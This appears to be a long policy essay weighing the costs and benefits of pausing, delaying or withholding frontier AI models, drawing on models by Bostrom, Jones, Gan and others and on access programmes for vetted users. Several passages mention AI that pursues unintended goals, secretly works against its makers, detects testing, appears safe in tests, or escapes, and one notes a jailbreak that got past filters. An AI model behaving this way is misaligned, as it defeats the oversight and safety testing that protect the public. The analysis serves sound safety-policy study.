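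Another commenter cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also be read as the fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. That averages 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have left now, so launching is better under the simplest model. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet the commenter thought a 97 percent chance of killing everyone was even worse, because in the first case the survivors could have descendants.

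Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how unequally the massacre would affect people. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even when the expected numbers match. The commenter replied that the problem remains in the more realistic models. With a 50 percent starting risk and 5 percent yearly progress, the best launch still carries a 32 percent risk. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing a risk is reasonable, but it helps little here, because launching a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is more than allowing a risk.

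Counting only people's own years of life also leaves out other things they want. They want their children to flourish and the world to go on, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom discusses family ties and thinks their effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

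Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The consent objection does not depend on the numbers in Bostrom's model, because if people have a right to refuse a gamble with their lives, a favourable life expectancy does not remove that right.

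He also accuses Bostrom of defending high risks in striking language while leaving himself free to say later that he was only exploring one moral view. The paper does state that its analysis implies no particular policy. But its abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and a hurried reader will remember that more easily than the disclaimer. Bostrom conceded in the comments that people may well quote the work this way.

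A more technical objection is that people may be able to live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved death rates first, the 7.3-year wait in the example would become 10.3 years. If medicine alone achieved everything Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the undiscounted formula would never justify a launch that carried any risk. He recognises this effect and calculates some examples but does not estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Someone who expects one within 20 years should favour a longer delay than his main results suggest.

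### Income and the taste for risk

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life, whereas the economist Charles Jones began with income. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked when a society should stop using an AI that makes it much richer but might kill everyone. The simplest version of his model has a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR. People in this model would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over 40 years in exchange for a 50-fold rise in consumption.

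A version of the break-even rule reproduces these numbers. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being, income grows by 10 percent a year, and each year of growth adds 0.1 unit however rich people already are (log utility). Another year of AI use then adds 0.1 unit but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. At first, the expected loss is 1 percent of 6 units, or 0.06, which is less than the gain, so people should continue. After 40 years of growth, life is worth 10 units and the expected loss has risen to 0.1, which equals the gain, so they should stop. By then they are about 55 times as rich and have run a total risk of 33 percent.

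Log utility probably exaggerates what extra money is worth to people who already have plenty. Economists measure how quickly extra income loses its value with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. When the coefficient is 2, a 10 percent rise in income benefits someone half as much after their income has doubled as it did before. If only the coefficient changes, from 1 to 2, people in the example should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of about 4 percent.

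Jones finds the same sharp change, with his models becoming quite conservative when the coefficient is 2 or more. The conference version of his paper extends this finding to AI that causes explosive growth, provided that well-being has an upper limit. In the example with a coefficient of 2, no income could make a year of life worth more than 7 units, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a one-off risk of extinction above 1 in 7.

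The prospect of a longer life makes people more willing to accept extinction risk from AI, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Someone who cares only about staying alive would see death from AI as no worse than death from cancer. Jones calculates that even people with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3 would accept about a 25 percent risk of extinction if AI halved death rates.

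In both Jones's and Bostrom's analyses, a cautious person would accept a large risk for the sake of medicine but only a small one for income. A delay that postpones better office software is therefore much easier to justify than an equally long delay to a cure for ageing.

### What a month of pause could buy

Neither Bostrom nor Jones looks closely at how a developer uses its computing power during a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that divides this power among customers, research on more capable AI, and research on safety. In the model, safety research produces knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous.

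Gan's example starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control.

The value of a month's pause in the model is

m × A − w

Here A is the danger still ahead, m is the rate at which safety work during the pause reduces that danger, and w is the danger of running the current model while the developer waits. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.386.

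At the start, w is only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. With the developer's usual amount of safety research, m is 0.086, so a month's pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. That lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. The benefit changes a great deal with the use the developer makes of the computers it had been using for capability research:

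| Use of the freed computing power | Value of a month's pause at the start | Approximate fall in the probability of catastrophe | Month after which a pause adds danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, with no dedicated safety research | 0.057 | 1.4 points | 14.8 |
| None; safety research continues at its usual level | 0.117 | 3.0 points | 15.9 |
| Safety research | 0.255 | 6.6 points | 16.7 |

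The value of a pause falls as development proceeds and turns negative near the end. By then the developer is running a dangerous model while it waits, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. These figures assume that the developer follows the same path after the pause as it would have without one.

Gan's result seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. Part of the difference is that Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, and his model includes no separate danger from the system during the pause. The rest comes from their assumptions about safety research. In Gan's basic case, research is equally productive throughout, and lessons from weak models apply fully to strong ones. A 12-month pause is then best at the beginning, and if the developer switches its research computers to safety work, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. If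 research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then, the best time for the pause is a little after month 9. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends on how well methods developed on one model work on a much stronger one, which safety researchers could study.

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both the monthly danger and the delay. In the example, the limit on danger is about 1.6 percent per company per month, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the example assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A policy that puts all computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the original development path a year late, keeps both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. Computing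 power keeps growing during that year, so capability research afterward needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety.

Customers lose a lot under that policy. If the regulator can rule out only safety research productivity below 69 percent of the assumed level, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and all of the value from the first two and a half years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the smallest possible loss is 4.1 percent of the five-year value, under a version of the policy that starts with seven and a half months of safety research. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce how much customers lose from caution, even before the research improved.

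### Moving computing power from customers to safety

A developer can also do more safety research without delaying its next model if it gives current customers less computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect, using the example of a developer that normally devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. Moving about 10 percentage points from customers to safety would roughly triple the safety share.

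This would cost customers 11.5 percent of the value of the services they receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the developer does more of the safety work early, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe falls to 51 percent, a 25 percent probability falls to 14 percent, and every model still arrives on its original date.

Taking the computing power from capability research instead would give safety researchers more time, but it would delay better models. Which choice harms customers less depends on whether the computers used for capability research can serve customers after the 18 months. If they can, finishing on time is valuable, and the developer should take the extra safety computing from customers. If they cannot, finishing late does customers little harm, and the developer should take some computing power from capability research too. In the main example, the answer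 changes when customers can use about 64 percent of all computing power after the finish.

Gan does not convert lost services into lives, so we cannot tell from the two papers alone whether a given reduction in risk is worth the lost services. At a starting risk of 75 percent, almost anyone would give up two months of AI services to lower it by 24 percentage points. If the starting risk were 1 in 10,000 and the danger fell by the same proportion, the reduction would be about 1 in 20,000, and the decision would be much closer for a harm less severe than the loss of human control.

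The numbers in both papers are assumptions, as Gan acknowledges. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the one-year limit on delay are the AI Futures Project's own judgements, as is the estimate that a strict safety regime could cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that cut. The resulting figure, that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, is therefore derived from a guess about how much the regime would reduce the risk.

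Gan also makes assumptions about how computing power is divided at the start, how quickly it grows, and how much better models serve customers. Other forecasters put the danger far below 75 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

### Which inputs decide the answer?

The values of L and B alone can change the answer by a factor of millions. The table below shows how much a month's delay must lower an already small risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

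| What counts | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a month's delay |
|---|---|
| All future people, over 1 billion years | About 1 in 12 billion |
| People now alive; an ordinary model whose delay leads to 1,000 deaths a month | About 1 in 8 million |
| People now alive; superintelligence that would let them live 1,400 years | About 1 in 500 |

The middle row divides 1,000 deaths by a world population of 8.2 billion. Of the three rows, it is closest to the decisions developers have faced so far, and it shows that someone with no special concern for future generations can still favour delay. If extinction is a real possibility, a person who counts only the living needs a large reduction in risk to justify delaying a cure for ageing, but only a tiny one to justify delaying a somewhat better model. If the worst outcome is a smaller disaster, the required reduction is larger.

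Once someone has settled these values, they still need to know how fast the risk falls during the delay, which nobody has measured directly. The available evidence suggests that this varies with the type of danger. Work on misuse filters can bring large gains, as it did in the tests by Sharma and colleagues. Progress on a model's own behaviour is less clear. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its alignment tests of the model it released afterwards gave mixed results.

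If these cases are typical, a delay of a few months is easier to defend when the developer is building a filter against a known kind of misuse than when it hopes to make a deceptive model honest. Deception may be the more serious danger, but a pause reduces it only if researchers have useful work to do in that time.

A short delay can also help a developer find out how fast safety is improving. Suppose outside testers get past a model's filters in 20 percent of attempts when the delay begins, 16 percent after a month and 13 percent after two. The success rate is falling by about a fifth each month, so the developer can estimate what a third month would achieve. If the figures are instead 20, 20 and 19 percent, more of the same work probably won't justify a longer delay. The estimate will be too optimistic if the filters have improved only against attacks the testers know, so the developer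 should bring in new testers before relying on the trend.

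## Can withholding a model increase the danger?

Withholding a dangerous model can create countervailing risks that make a catastrophe more likely. Less careful rivals may catch up while the developer waits, and harms that appear only in everyday use stay hidden. If the developer keeps using the model to build stronger ones, everyone else also falls further behind what AI can do.

If the leading company stops developing better models, its rivals close the gap. If it continues development but delays releasing a finished model, it may slow them down, because they cannot use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers. The fear that caution hands the lead to reckless companies is therefore mainly an objection to pausing development. It applies to a delayed release only if the company loses so much revenue that it can no longer afford to keep up.

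### Rivals that keep going

Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading AI companies paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and take bigger risks. He says companies can reduce the risk with burdensome steps, such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks wrong, but need a lead to take them. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause regardless of what others do.

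The blogger Scott Alexander extended the argument in his essay "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts that it will happen. He therefore wants careful companies to stay ahead so that they can use their lead for safety work when AI becomes most dangerous, which they could not do if they stopped today.

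How soon rivals would set the pace depends on how long they take to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing a fixed share of the leader's extra knowledge each month.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose the follower is 100 points behind and gains about 17 points a month, 13 of them by learning from the leader. While the leader moves equally fast, the gap stays at 100 points, which is about six months of progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy each month, so it slows down. After six months it is still 31 points behind and gaining fewer than 8 points a month. It catches up after 12 months, so the leader can halt for twice as long as its six-month lead before losing it.

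The 12 months are an assumption of the model. The AI Futures Project had judged that a lead of four to eight months would last about a year after a halt, and Gan calculated that for this to be true, the follower must initially get 81 percent of its progress from copying the leader. Its own research would then be as slow as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4.

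Gan also assumes that the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, and that its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. As in Gan's other papers, the model covers the last stage before AI surpasses top experts, and the leader has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it races at full speed. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

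| What the leader does while the follower races | If the first country to finish ends the danger from the other | If the follower carries on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and moves research computers to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
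| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Limits the danger it creates each month | 97% | 99% |

In the first column, a lone pause at the start greatly reduces the danger, provided that the leader uses the pause for safety research. The last two policies increase the danger, even though each makes the leader's own models safer. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous models. Under the monthly limit, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

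In this model, an early lone pause therefore does not increase the danger, but some late slowdowns do. The first column assumes that the winner can stop the loser's AI from causing a catastrophe, perhaps with defences built by the winner's own AI. Without that assumption, the lone pause barely helps, but none of the policies is worse than racing, which almost always ends in disaster.

A single company can pause for less time than a country can before losing its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead that it could use for a pause. If halting doubled that lead, as it does in Gan's main case, the company could stop for less than two months before a competitor overtook it. Decker's objection is therefore much stronger against a year-long pause by one American company than against one by the whole American industry.

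### A pause as a signal

The AI Futures Project takes competition with China seriously but still wants an early pause. Lifland argues that pausing would buy time and show the Chinese government that the United States was serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

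*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes something similar for a single company. The company would announce that it had stopped training new frontier models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its competitors did not follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than first agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

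Alexander thought it would be easier to get companies to promise that they would pause if others did. Irving replied that such a promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do. But Irving's own plan partly shares this problem, because the company that paused must eventually judge whether the others have followed. A competitor might, for example, announce a pause and quietly continue with smaller experiments.

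Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the alternative of racing ahead now to pause later. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he writes that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as a cruder wish for national dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to beat the bad side. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that believes itself careful speeds up to gain a lead, all of them reach the dangerous stage sooner, and perhaps none has a lead it can use to pause.

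A pause is more convincing than an essay because the company has to give something up. There is little evidence yet that competitors respond to pauses. On November 30, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delays, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI, but the timing alone doesn't prove that one company influenced the other.

In Gan's model, a country that pauses alone has a reason to open talks early. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 percent from a lone pause. The advantage of an agreement is that both can wait longer without either falling behind. A joint 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7 percent, but it is 79 percent if the follower still poses a danger after the leader finishes.

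Even under an agreement, each country would be tempted to advance in secret, so inspectors would have to make cheating unattractive. This is harder when the other country has little time to respond. If the follower had the leader's computing power and could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, the agreement would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader that uses up most of its lead by pausing alone therefore risks making a later agreement harder to enforce.

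Even a joint pause gets harder to enforce, because both countries keep adding computers. In Gan's example, the follower could catch up by cheating in 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for about 32 months. These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, including how much each government cares about controlling the technology.

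### Harms that appear only in use

Suppose a developer withholds a model because nobody knows how much harm it would do. Whether waiting helps depends on how people find out.

In a 2023 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about AI's harms over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Adopting AI slowly therefore lets society learn more before committing to it, which is most valuable when adoption would be hard to reverse.

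Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares "lab learning" with learning by doing. In Gans's version of learning by doing, people can discover a technology's harm only by using it, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice. If nobody uses it, regulators learn nothing about the harm during the delay.

An invented two-period example shows how much this matters. If everyone uses AI, it brings a benefit of 1 per period, but if it turns out to be harmful, it also causes damage of 3 per period. If only half of potential users adopt it, the benefit, the damage and the chance of discovering the harm are all halved. Laboratory tests, where they work, have an 80 percent chance of finding the harm within one period.

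| Chance that AI is harmful | How people learn | Best level of use in the first period if they can go back | Best level if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | By using it | Everyone | 58% |
| 35% | By using it | Everyone | 46% |
| 30% | In the laboratory | Everyone | Nobody |
| 35% | In the laboratory | Nobody | Nobody |

At a 35 percent chance of harm, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.05, because the expected damage is 1.05 and the benefit is 1. A regulator who could learn nothing from the technology's use would ban it. But if people can learn by using it and stop if it proves harmful, there is a 65 percent chance that they will find it safe and gain 1 in the second period. The expected net benefit over both periods is then 0.60, so even a pessimistic regulator should let everyone try it.

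If people cannot reverse their adoption of AI, the regulator should let a little under half of them adopt it, which limits the lasting damage while still giving a fair chance of discovering the harm. At a 30 percent chance of harm, a regulator who could learn nothing would let everyone adopt AI, so the prospect of learning is a reason to hold some people back. This matches Gans's general result that, when people cannot reverse a change, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and pessimists less so.

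If laboratory tests are available, nobody should adopt an irreversible technology in the first period at either level of risk, because the tests can provide most of the information without exposing anyone. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay is strongest when such tests are possible.

Neither model quite fits a catastrophe. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, so a small trial causes little harm. But one user might be enough to start an epidemic with an AI model's help, and the deaths would not be proportional to the number of users. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, people would learn of the danger too late for the knowledge to be useful.

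While a model is withheld, developers have to rely on tests before release, so they learn from the delay only if the tests work. Gans expects laboratory results to hold elsewhere when the thing being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as a drug usually does. The results are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. An AI tutor might discourage students in a short trial but help them over several years once teachers learn to use it. Laboratory results are even less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested.

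Some warnings come from public use before serious harm occurs. The jailbreak that apparently led to the order against Fable 5 came to light within three days of the model's release. Thousands of users trying to get past a filter for harmless or petty reasons can reveal a weakness that the company's testers missed. This helps only if the company learns of the weakness before someone uses it to do serious damage.

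Whether a developer can withdraw a model also depends on how it was released. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer when the government ordered it to, but nobody can recall published weights. Gans's case for early use is therefore good for a model offered through the developer's own service whose likely harms are ordinary, but weak for published weights that could help someone make a biological weapon. In that case, the developer has good reason to wait for better tests.

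### The gap between internal and public models

A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got access to a model of its class.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project's second blog, argues against withholding models from the public. It describes a company that uses an AI model to build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals its makers did not intend, or serves only a few people at the top of the company, it may build a successor with the same goals or loyalties. The decisive mistake would then happen inside the company, before it considers releasing a system that could take over.

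Checks before public release come too late to prevent this. The more capable system might appear safe in tests, persuade people to release it, or escape. Competitors would also pressure the company to sell something so useful. The author therefore thinks a company should not delay public release unless it also slows development and its own use of the model.

When withheld models are far more capable than released ones, governments and the public cannot respond to abilities they have never seen, and independent researchers cannot use or study the best models. The few people with access also gain power over everyone else. The author thinks giving the model to selected partners solves only a small part of this problem, because society learns what a system can do when a great many people use it.

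In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton estimated the gap at Anthropic from a METR chart. From late February to late September 2026, the best model available to most employees averaged about 5 points ahead of the best public one on a capability index called AECI. Counting the 19 days without Fable 5, the average rises to 5.4. This is one person's calculation for one company, and it does not measure how much those 5 points sped up Anthropic's research. But it is good evidence that the gap lasted for months and did not close when Fable 5 came out.

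### Waiting before a model builds its successor

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law to slow companies' internal use of new models. A company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, initially 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic's own 14-day trial is a short version of this rule. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

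A short wait can add up if it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout, these delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. By the same method, the company's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

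Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the trial of a 14-day wait after each model hopelessly inadequate, because over six more generations it would add only 84 days before Anthropic could no longer control its AI. Häggström also criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt a longer wait unless competitors do too, and thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

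Gan's figures offer some support for Amodei's refusal. A rule that makes the leader do its research with older models closely resembles a waiting period. When Gan ignores the follower, the rule lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent, but when the follower is racing, it raises the chance that someone causes one from 80 to 87 percent. Applying the rule to both countries would remove much of this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Both points make a rule for the whole American industry more defensible than one for Anthropic alone.

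Another design would require a company to test a model for a fixed period before using it internally for anything else. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests starting with 10 days and perhaps working up to 90. The period would begin when the company gave an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which would also make it hard to swap in a different model later. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a corrected model could stop one already causing damage. This design would keep a flawed model out of all the company's work, while Amodei's would keep it only out of research on stronger models.

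### Should the model be public while the developer waits?

A waiting period slows internal research but doesn't show outsiders what the company has built. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would therefore add the condition that a company can use a model to build its successor only after the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

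Patel would still give companies time to build filters and make their models honest. The public version could also refuse to help with advanced AI research, so foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their work during the wait. If the rule covered the whole industry, Patel expects it to alert governments and the public, help researchers find faults in alignment, and keep the leading company from gaining too much power.

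Without such a rule, Patel expects the gap to grow. As AI research speeds up, a three-month delay will mean a larger difference in ability. A public release also takes much work that internal use does not, including filters, legal checks and agreements with cloud companies. A company close to superintelligence may decide that reaching it first is worth more than selling its current model. It may also fear that each release will provoke the government by threatening more jobs, while private research attracts less attention.

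Patel describes the opposite view, held by some people, that the best models inside these companies are already too powerful ever to release, or will be within months. A determined user might eventually get such a model to help with a biological weapon, and its monitoring systems might not detect this. Patel answers that a company that cannot trust a model with the public certainly should not trust it to build the next one.

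Some evidence suggests that companies are less careful with models they use internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

But a model can be too dangerous for the public and reasonably safe inside the company. Suppose a model always does what its user asks and is very good at designing viruses. If it were released to the public, one murderous user in a million could cause a disaster. A few hundred supervised engineers using it to write software would pose much less danger. Now suppose another model knows little biology but secretly works against its makers. Releasing it might do limited harm, while letting it train its successor could be catastrophic. Patel's answer is convincing for the second model but not for the first.

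His rule could also tempt companies to release models too soon. If the 90 days start only at release, a company loses a week of research with its best model for every week it spends improving the filters. A company racing its competitors might settle for weaker filters. Regulators could reduce the temptation by setting a standard that a model must meet before the 90 days start, but they would need reliable tests of the filters.

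*Beware delaying public deployment* also gives reasons for caution. Perhaps the greatest drawback of release is that competitors can use a public model to automate their research or train their own models on its answers, which shortens the time to dangerous AI and shrinks the leader's advantage. Delay probably also reduces deliberate misuse over the first weeks or months, though its effect over the next one to five years is unclear. Overall, the paper still favours release for most models and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

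The case for withholding a model depends on the type of danger. A developer worried about misuse by outsiders can reasonably keep a model from them while its own supervised staff use it for ordinary work. But if the worry is that the model itself has the wrong aims, withholding it from the public while using it to help build its successor leaves the most dangerous use in place.

### Defenders without tools

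Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it to protect others. Developers can avoid this by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public release far behind defenders' access, so that trusted defenders always have better tools than attackers. But this would be expensive for the economy, and a developer would have to keep doing it for years. If the developer then suddenly released a much stronger model, the public might be less prepared than if the improvements had come gradually.

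The case for a head start also depends on the field. In computer security, defenders need the same skill as attackers, because flaws have to be found before they can be repaired. In biology, attackers probably have a greater natural advantage, but a developer can refuse dangerous questions without hindering defenders as much. A filter that helps against biological weapons could therefore be a poor way to protect software.

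Similar questions arise when a company withholds a discovery. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

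That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published an article opposing a slowdown in the research, "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less". She argued for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Suppose banks need two years to replace a weak code, and a hostile government will discover the weakness on its own in three. If researchers find it now and warn the banks privately, the banks finish a year before the attacks could begin. If the researchers wait two years to warn them, the banks are exposed for a year. If the researchers never look, the banks start work only after the first attacks and are exposed for two years. Publishing the full method today would also expose them for two years, starting immediately. The researchers should therefore first tell the people who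 can repair the weakness, and guard the details until it is fixed.

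## Can the cost of delay be cut without accepting more risk?

Sometimes it can. Graham and Wiener argued that an agency facing a tradeoff between two risks should look for a risk-superior option, one that lowers both, before deciding which risk to accept.

Suppose 1 million people ask a model questions each day and 100 of them want help with a weapon. A filter stops 95 of the 100 but also turns away 10,000 people with innocent questions. Making the filter less sensitive, so that it turns away 4,000 innocent people and stops 85 dangerous ones, would be an ordinary tradeoff. If the developer instead trains a filter that turns away 4,000 innocent people and stops 97 dangerous ones, it has found a risk-superior option. Most users cannot tell these changes apart because they notice only that the model refuses less often.

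### Blocking a use instead of a model

The simplest way to shorten a delay is to release the model and block only its dangerous uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Most users get the model immediately, and only people whose work resembles an attacker's have to wait.

With the next version, programmers using Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of that improvement came from filters that better recognised harmless work. The rest came from a decision to let the public use the model to find software flaws, which the company had previously blocked. Attackers also need to find flaws, so this decision accepted some risk in exchange for better defence. Anthropic still redirects requests for exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) to an older model.

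The August update that cut diversions by about 85 percent applied only to elementary biology and medical questions. Requests about research and drug development still went to the older Opus models, so students and nurses benefited far more than virologists.

Anthropic had two outside organisations test the new cybersecurity filters, and Gray Swan, a security company, ran automated attacks on them. Nobody found a way around them that Anthropic rated critical. This is reasonable evidence that the filters remained strong, although testers can only try the attacks they think of.

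A developer can also share a model's results without giving users direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model. Since August, large business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, each of which a person must approve, but they cannot ask the model to write an attack.

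*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, in which security firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike use the model to help their customers. A hospital with no security experts might gain more from this than from direct access to the model. Some risk remains, because an attacker could submit somebody else's code and get a list of its flaws. The method also suits tasks with a definite product, such as a software fix, so a biologist who needs to ask a hundred questions to explore an idea would get little from it.

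### Access for vetted users

Both companies also lift some filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. The table lists the cybersecurity tiers in late 2026. Penetration testing means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Individual approval covers one person |
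| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work | Normal filters on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Separate approval for the strongest cyber model |

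Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual applying for the first tier needs a paid plan, a government identity document and possibly a live selfie. The company aims to decide within two days. For the Red Team tier it aims for two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. It sets no target for the Specialized tier, where it and the US government jointly review every applicant.

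These rules opened Mythos-class models to people whom the first programme left out. Anthropic's launch partners had Mythos Preview by April, and about six months later, by October 6, a volunteer who maintains free software could apply for a newer model of that class. Money is another barrier, so Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI also invites nonprofits and maintainers to apply for Daybreak access credits.

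Large institutions still have an advantage. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. OpenAI does not accept individual applications for Red. In Blue, it keeps the normal filters on Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, so an independent researcher gets fewer refusals only from older or less capable models, though OpenAI is working on extending the exemption for Astra.

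Biologists have waited longer for access than security teams. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it developed with the US government. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, only a set of American organisations could use the model.

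In the company's own tests, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Laboratories confirmed that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent in the field. Scientists outside the programme can use Opus 5, so how much they lose by not having Mythos 5.1 depends on how well Opus 5 would have done on the same targets.

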